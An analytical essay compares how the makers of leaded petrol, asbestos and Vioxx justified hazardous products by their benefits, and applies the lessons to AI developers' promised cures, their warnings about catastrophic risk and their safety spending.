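The Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1926 that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol. According to Kovarik, one member estimated public exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. An engine could not have kept retaining lead at that rate for long, because at about three grams of lead per gallon, a car driven 10,000 miles a year would have accumulated roughly a kilogram and a half annually.

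The committee members knew they had examined few people for only a short time. They warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and that the investigation must not lapse. It did lapse, and for about 40 years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a professor in Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. He taught that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a threshold.

In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead to date the earth, published evidence that the northern hemisphere's air contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding, and oil executives on his university's board pressed for his dismissal. Later studies supported him. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes damage to children's intelligence and millions of early deaths to the lead in petrol, and says that no level of lead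 is safe.

Even if the 1926 experts had written yearly committee reports, these might not have stopped the harm, because doctors could not yet measure small effects on children's brains. But independent researchers could have measured the lead in city air decades before Patterson did. In a speech a month before the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech.

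### Asbestos and the lives it saved

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire extremely well and that people can weave into cloth, spray onto steel or mix into cement. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* (2023) argues that asbestos did much to control the fires that killed thousands of people a year in crowded, growing cities. *Asbestos and Fire*, by the historian Rachel Maines, suggests that asbestos and other fire-prevention technologies worked so well that people forgot the danger of fire.

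The industry made the same case less carefully. According to *Playing with fire* (Dunn, 1976), it spent £1 million in 1976 on a British advertising campaign that showed firefighters in asbestos clothing and cars with asbestos brakes. Matthew Swetonic (1973), who ran the American industry's information association, complained to manufacturers that the press took no interest in the "good" asbestos does in protecting lives and property, but he didn't say how many lives.

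An estimate of the lives saved by asbestos insulation would have depended on what it was compared with. In an invented example, fires over 30 years kill 60 people in buildings with bare boilers and pipes, but only ten in similar buildings with asbestos insulation. The manufacturer could claim that asbestos saved 50 lives. But if glass-fibre insulation would have kept the deaths to 12, asbestos saved only two more lives than glass fibre would have. Sprinklers, brick walls, better exits and faster fire brigades also reduced deaths, so crediting asbestos with the whole decline in city fires overstates its effect.

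The argument continued after asbestos fell out of favour. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commentator Steven Milloy suggested that the World Trade Center might have stood longer if its builders had not switched from asbestos to another fireproofing material during construction. A few more minutes could have saved many people. But federal investigators later concluded that the aircraft knocked much of the fireproofing off the steel, and asbestos fireproofing might have come off too.

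Builders often had little choice of material. Maines's *Engineering Standards as Collaborative Projects* examines a national standard for insulating boilers that hundreds of American building codes adopted. Between 1943 and 1991, the standard approved nine types of insulation. Eight contained asbestos, and the ninth could not be used on hot pipes. A manufacturer could truthfully tell builders that only asbestos insulation met the code for hot pipes, but this showed only that no other type had been approved for them.

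Substitutes can also be worse than what they replace. In 1991 an American court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban, partly because the government had not properly considered whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often. This was a fair concern, but it did not justify keeping asbestos in roof tiles.

### What the asbestos companies knew

Doctors knew that asbestos was dangerous long before most of the public did. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the first published X-ray changes in exposed workers to 1918, and reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos company wrote to a lawyer at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

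Companies paid for much of the early research on asbestos. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, began funding animal experiments at a laboratory in New York State in 1929. Science for the People's *Asbestos* says the experiments went on for 25 years but were so poor that a government institute later found them useless for setting a safety standard. The company could still cite the experiments as proof that it had long been concerned about health.

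By 1973 Swetonic no longer disputed the danger when he spoke to manufacturers. He told them that insulation workers were dying from asbestos diseases "at an appalling rate". He showed a chart in which asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) accounted for 34% of deaths among members of the insulation workers' union. Asbestos did not cause the full 34%, because some of the men with lung cancer would have developed it anyway from smoking, and estimates of harm have to allow for other causes just as estimates of benefit do.

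In the same speech he called it good news that a survey had found only 22% of Americans knew asbestos was a health hazard. He thought the industry would win its battle with the press when newspapers stopped printing anything about asbestos.

*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* cites a World Health Organization estimate that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 107,000 people a year. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many more lives asbestos saved than its substitutes would have. That number may have been large in 1900, when there were few substitutes, and was probably much smaller by 1970. Defending asbestos because it saved lives could therefore have been reasonable in 1900 but not in 1970, even though the fibres resisted fire just as well.

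### Vioxx and the choice of comparison

Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block both an enzyme involved in pain and a related one that protects the stomach. Merck designed Vioxx to block only the enzyme involved in pain.

To find out whether this helped, researchers ran a trial called VIGOR with 8,076 people who had rheumatoid arthritis. They randomly assigned about half to Vioxx and the rest to naproxen, an older painkiller. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that the trial excluded people with severe heart disease and did not let participants take low-dose aspirin to protect the heart. The two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well, so the main benefit of Vioxx over naproxen had to be to the stomach.

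The benefit was real. The table gives events per 1,000 patients treated for a year. The first row comes from *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials*, the second from the published trial report and the third from data that Merck gave the FDA.

| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events in the upper gut | 21 | 45 |
| The most serious of these, such as heavy bleeding | 6 | 14 |
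| Serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes | 17 | 7 |

Treating 1,000 patients with Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year prevented 24 stomach events but caused, or at least failed to prevent, ten heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Most of the 24 were ulcers that could heal. Among the most serious events, there were eight fewer in the gut and ten more in the heart or blood vessels.

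Reviews differ on whether patients in the trial who took Vioxx had four or five times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen. The report published in November 2000 listed 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. It left out three more in the Vioxx group, which would have brought that total to 20. The stated reason was that those three happened after the cut-off date for heart problems, but the cut-off for stomach events was a month later.

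The report suggested that the difference arose because naproxen had prevented heart attacks, much as aspirin does, and not because Vioxx had caused them. The trial could not settle this because no group took a placebo. The explanation was plausible up to a point, since naproxen does affect blood clotting. But to account for 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against four on naproxen, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. If naproxen had prevented a third, its group would have had about six heart attacks without the drug, still far fewer than 20. Chance could partly explain the difference because the numbers were so small, but this was a reason to run another trial, not to assume that Vioxx was safe.

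Later evidence went against Merck. *What do we know about communicating risk?* cites an analysis in which people taking naproxen had almost exactly the same risk of cardiovascular events as people taking no such drug, while the risk for people taking Vioxx was 26% higher. In a later trial of 2,586 people with a history of bowel growths, 46 of those on Vioxx had blood-clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 26 on a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that these results led Merck to withdraw the drug in 2004. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

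Outsiders were able to see the problem earlier because Merck had to give its data to the FDA. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that used unpublished FDA figures to show a significant rise in serious cardiovascular events. The FDA made Merck add information about heart risks to the label that year, but it acted too slowly, and the drug stayed on sale for two more years.

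Vioxx may still have been a good choice for a patient with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers. But many people who took it had little to gain. In a trial of patients with osteoarthritis, who generally had fewer stomach problems, Vioxx prevented about 11 stomach events per 1,000 patients a year, less than half as many as in VIGOR. Doctors could also have given some patients naproxen with a drug that reduces stomach acid. As with the blood test for the invented heart drug, a company can measure a benefit accurately even when people could get that benefit without the risk.

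### The four questions side by side

| | How concrete was the benefit? | What could the product take credit for? | What was it measured against? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Less knock at once, and 50% more miles per gallon in future engines | Stopping the knock, with new engines sharing credit for any fuel saved | Untreated petrol, leaving out alcohol and benzol blends | A public committee for seven months, then mainly scientists paid by industry |
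| Asbestos | Fire resistance that anyone could test, but no agreed number of lives | Part of a decline in fire deaths that sprinklers and fire brigades also helped cause | Often no fire protection at all | Laboratories tested the material, but nobody audited the lives saved |
| Vioxx | 24 fewer stomach events per 1,000 patients a year | Nearly all of the difference, because the trial was randomised | Naproxen alone | The FDA and outside researchers, who could see unpublished data |
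| AI promises | A few amounts and dates for cures, but rarely a test of failure | Many mathematical results, while the clearest benefits to patients came from narrow AI | Often a world without advanced AI | Nobody with the power to make developers prove the benefit |

Vioxx does best on these questions, which shows a limit of the questions: they test whether a benefit is real, not whether it exceeds the harm. A product can do well on all of them and still be too dangerous to sell. Nor does a poor result rule a product out, since it may turn out to be harmless and useful. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone ran a large randomised trial of it.

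The promises made for AI most resemble those made for leaded petrol. In both cases, the developer could demonstrate something impressive immediately and asked the public to accept a risk for a much larger gain later. Frontier AI is harder to compare with its alternatives, however. An engineer in 1925 could put alcohol in the same engine and listen for the knock, but nobody can observe the next ten years of medicine both with frontier models and with only narrow tools.

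### Benefits that lie in the future

A critic of the AI companies can argue that they have less evidence for the benefits they promise than the older firms had. An inspector could test asbestos's fire resistance with a flame, and researchers needed less than a year to measure Vioxx's benefit for the stomach. The cures Amodei predicts depend on an AI system that doesn't exist. On his timetable, people would also face the system's greatest dangers before they had most of its medical benefits, whereas Vioxx could relieve a patient's pain the same day.

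The developers can answer that the benefits they promise are much larger. Hardly anyone would accept even a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe for quieter engines, but many people might accept some risk to end most disease. Patients could also take naproxen instead of Vioxx, whereas no existing drug comes close to curing Alzheimer's. If powerful AI were the only way to cure it within a generation, the objection that leaded petrol had safer alternatives would have no equivalent here. The closest alternatives are narrow AI and slower development, and their prospects are uncertain too.

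However, the size of a benefit has to be multiplied by the probability that it arrives. That probability is nearly 100% for a firm that has already measured its benefit. A firm that is forecasting doesn't know the probability, and a very large promised benefit makes it easy to forget this step. If a cure would save 100 million lives but has only a 5% chance of arriving because of the next model, it counts as five million lives in the calculation.

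At the 1925 conference, Thompson, an official from the Bureau of Standards, warned that people see "concrete immediate dangers" more easily than industrial advantages, and might therefore reject useful things. That can happen, but with leaded petrol the public saw the advantages more easily. Drivers quickly noticed that their engines ran better, while nobody could see a child's intelligence falling by a few points. With AI, the imbalance could go either way. Someone who uses Claude every day sees its advantages and has never seen an AI catastrophe, while someone who doesn't use it may have read mainly about the dangers.

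Howard also held claims of harm and claims of benefit to different standards. He said the conference should be guided by "not fears but facts" about the hazard, but relied on his "optimistic engineering friends" for the claim that petrol might go twice as far. Amodei improves on this by accepting forecasts of both benefit and harm, and he gives a probability for the harm. Anyone who dismisses the danger of AI as speculation while counting on future cures is applying Howard's double standard.

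American regulators eventually rejected Howard's standard for lead. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, it interpreted the law as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The official who wrote the proposal still struggled to find scientists who would support it in public.

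### Whether admitting the danger helps the defence

The older firms disputed their products' dangers or kept quiet about them, but AI developers publicly warn about theirs. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters found that few if any companies had ever suggested their own product could lead to human extinction. Swetonic was pleased that 78% of Americans hadn't heard about the danger of asbestos. Amodei has spent years telling people about the danger of AI, despite complaints from investors.

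A warning is most useful to people who can act on it. If Merck had told patients plainly in 2000 that VIGOR had found five times as many heart attacks among people on Vioxx, many could have asked their doctors for something else. If a landlord tells his tenants that the boiler might explode, they can move out. The family next door can't, and may not even have heard the warning, so it doesn't protect them unless someone makes him repair the boiler.

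Candour about AI has some value even to people who can't avoid the risk themselves, because governments can act for them. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have used what developers know about the dangers to write rules on catastrophic risk. Politicians who want to restrict AI can also quote the developers' chief executives, whereas in 1925 Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton had to fight for a hearing on the dangers of leaded petrol against companies that said there was nothing to fear.

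But companies have sold products with warnings before. In April 1976 a British minister told Parliament that the asbestos industry had agreed to put warning labels on do-it-yourself materials and some household goods (Hansard, 1976). A man who read the label before sawing an asbestos board could wear a mask, but his children in the next room were no safer unless he also kept the dust away from them. Britain didn't ban the most common type of asbestos until 1999.

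A developer who says that there is a 25% chance of things going really badly also cannot claim that nobody could have known. His only defence is that going ahead is justified. If the managers of a refinery had no way of knowing that a chemical was poisonous, we may pity them as well as the workers. If they knew that it might kill someone and carried on, they need a very good reason, and without one we usually judge them more severely, both morally and legally. A surgeon can have such a reason, because her patient needs the operation and has agreed to the risk.

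The warnings are also less frank about some subjects than others. thezvi complains that in its S-1 prospectus, Anthropic also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Hindustan Times reports that the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, though Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety.

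A company's actions can also matter more than its admissions. Ethyl denied that its petrol endangered the public, yet it stopped selling it for about a year while experts investigated. Anthropic says its technology might endanger everyone but continues to train more capable models. Ethyl could stop more easily because it controlled the supply of tetraethyl lead, whereas Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it stopped. Ethyl's pause achieved little because the experts had too little time and nobody independent continued their work. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for AI safety could be wasted in the same way if only people who profit from the models could study them.

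Candour is a good reason to trust the AI companies more than the asbestos companies. But it isn't evidence that the benefits of AI exceed the risks, because a developer's talking about them doesn't change how many people a cure would save or a catastrophe would kill.

### Hazardous technologies that turned out well

These three cases are a biased sample, because they are famous for ending badly. In November 1924, a *New York Times* editorial that Kovarik quotes defended leaded petrol on the grounds that nobody wanted to stop making explosives or aeroplanes, which were also dangerous. The editorial was wrong about lead, but the same defence of aeroplanes would have been correct, since they have become very safe and useful.

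Suppose that companies defend 100 hazardous products by their benefits, and that ten become disasters. In all ten cases the company ignored a safer alternative. But so did the makers of 45 of the 90 products that turned out well. A historian who studied only the disasters would find the same failing every time and might think it a sure sign of trouble. In fact, only ten of the 55 products with that failing, or 18%, were disasters. The failing would be worth investigating, since it nearly doubles the risk from 10%, but it would not be proof. (Nobody has done this count for real products.)

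The polio vaccine shows what good answers to the four questions can look like. In 1954 Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who had not developed the vaccine, tested it on American schoolchildren. In one part of the trial, about 400,000 children received either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. Paralytic polio struck 57 per 100,000 children given the placebo and 16 per 100,000 given the vaccine. The trial measured a precise benefit, showed that the vaccine had caused it, used children without the vaccine as the baseline, and was run by someone with no product to sell.

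The polio vaccine was still hazardous. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold batches that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government suspended vaccination, tightened the rules for making and testing the vaccine, and then resumed vaccination. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 35,000 in 1953 to about 5,500 in 1957. The Cutter deaths were real, but an opponent who cited only them would have been wrong to conclude that people should abandon the vaccine.

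Frontier AI could turn out like the vaccine rather than like leaded petrol, and we can't work out how likely that is from the three failures. They are better evidence of how a defence goes wrong. Ethyl left out the alternatives to leaded petrol, and the asbestos industry claimed that its product saved lives without counting how many. The VIGOR report attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of the older drug, when Vioxx probably caused it. AI developers can avoid all of these mistakes, as Francis did.

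The comparison also understates the possible harm from AI, because an extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. In the earlier cases, Merck could withdraw Vioxx, governments could take lead out of petrol even after half a century of mistakes, and vaccine makers could learn from the Cutter accident.
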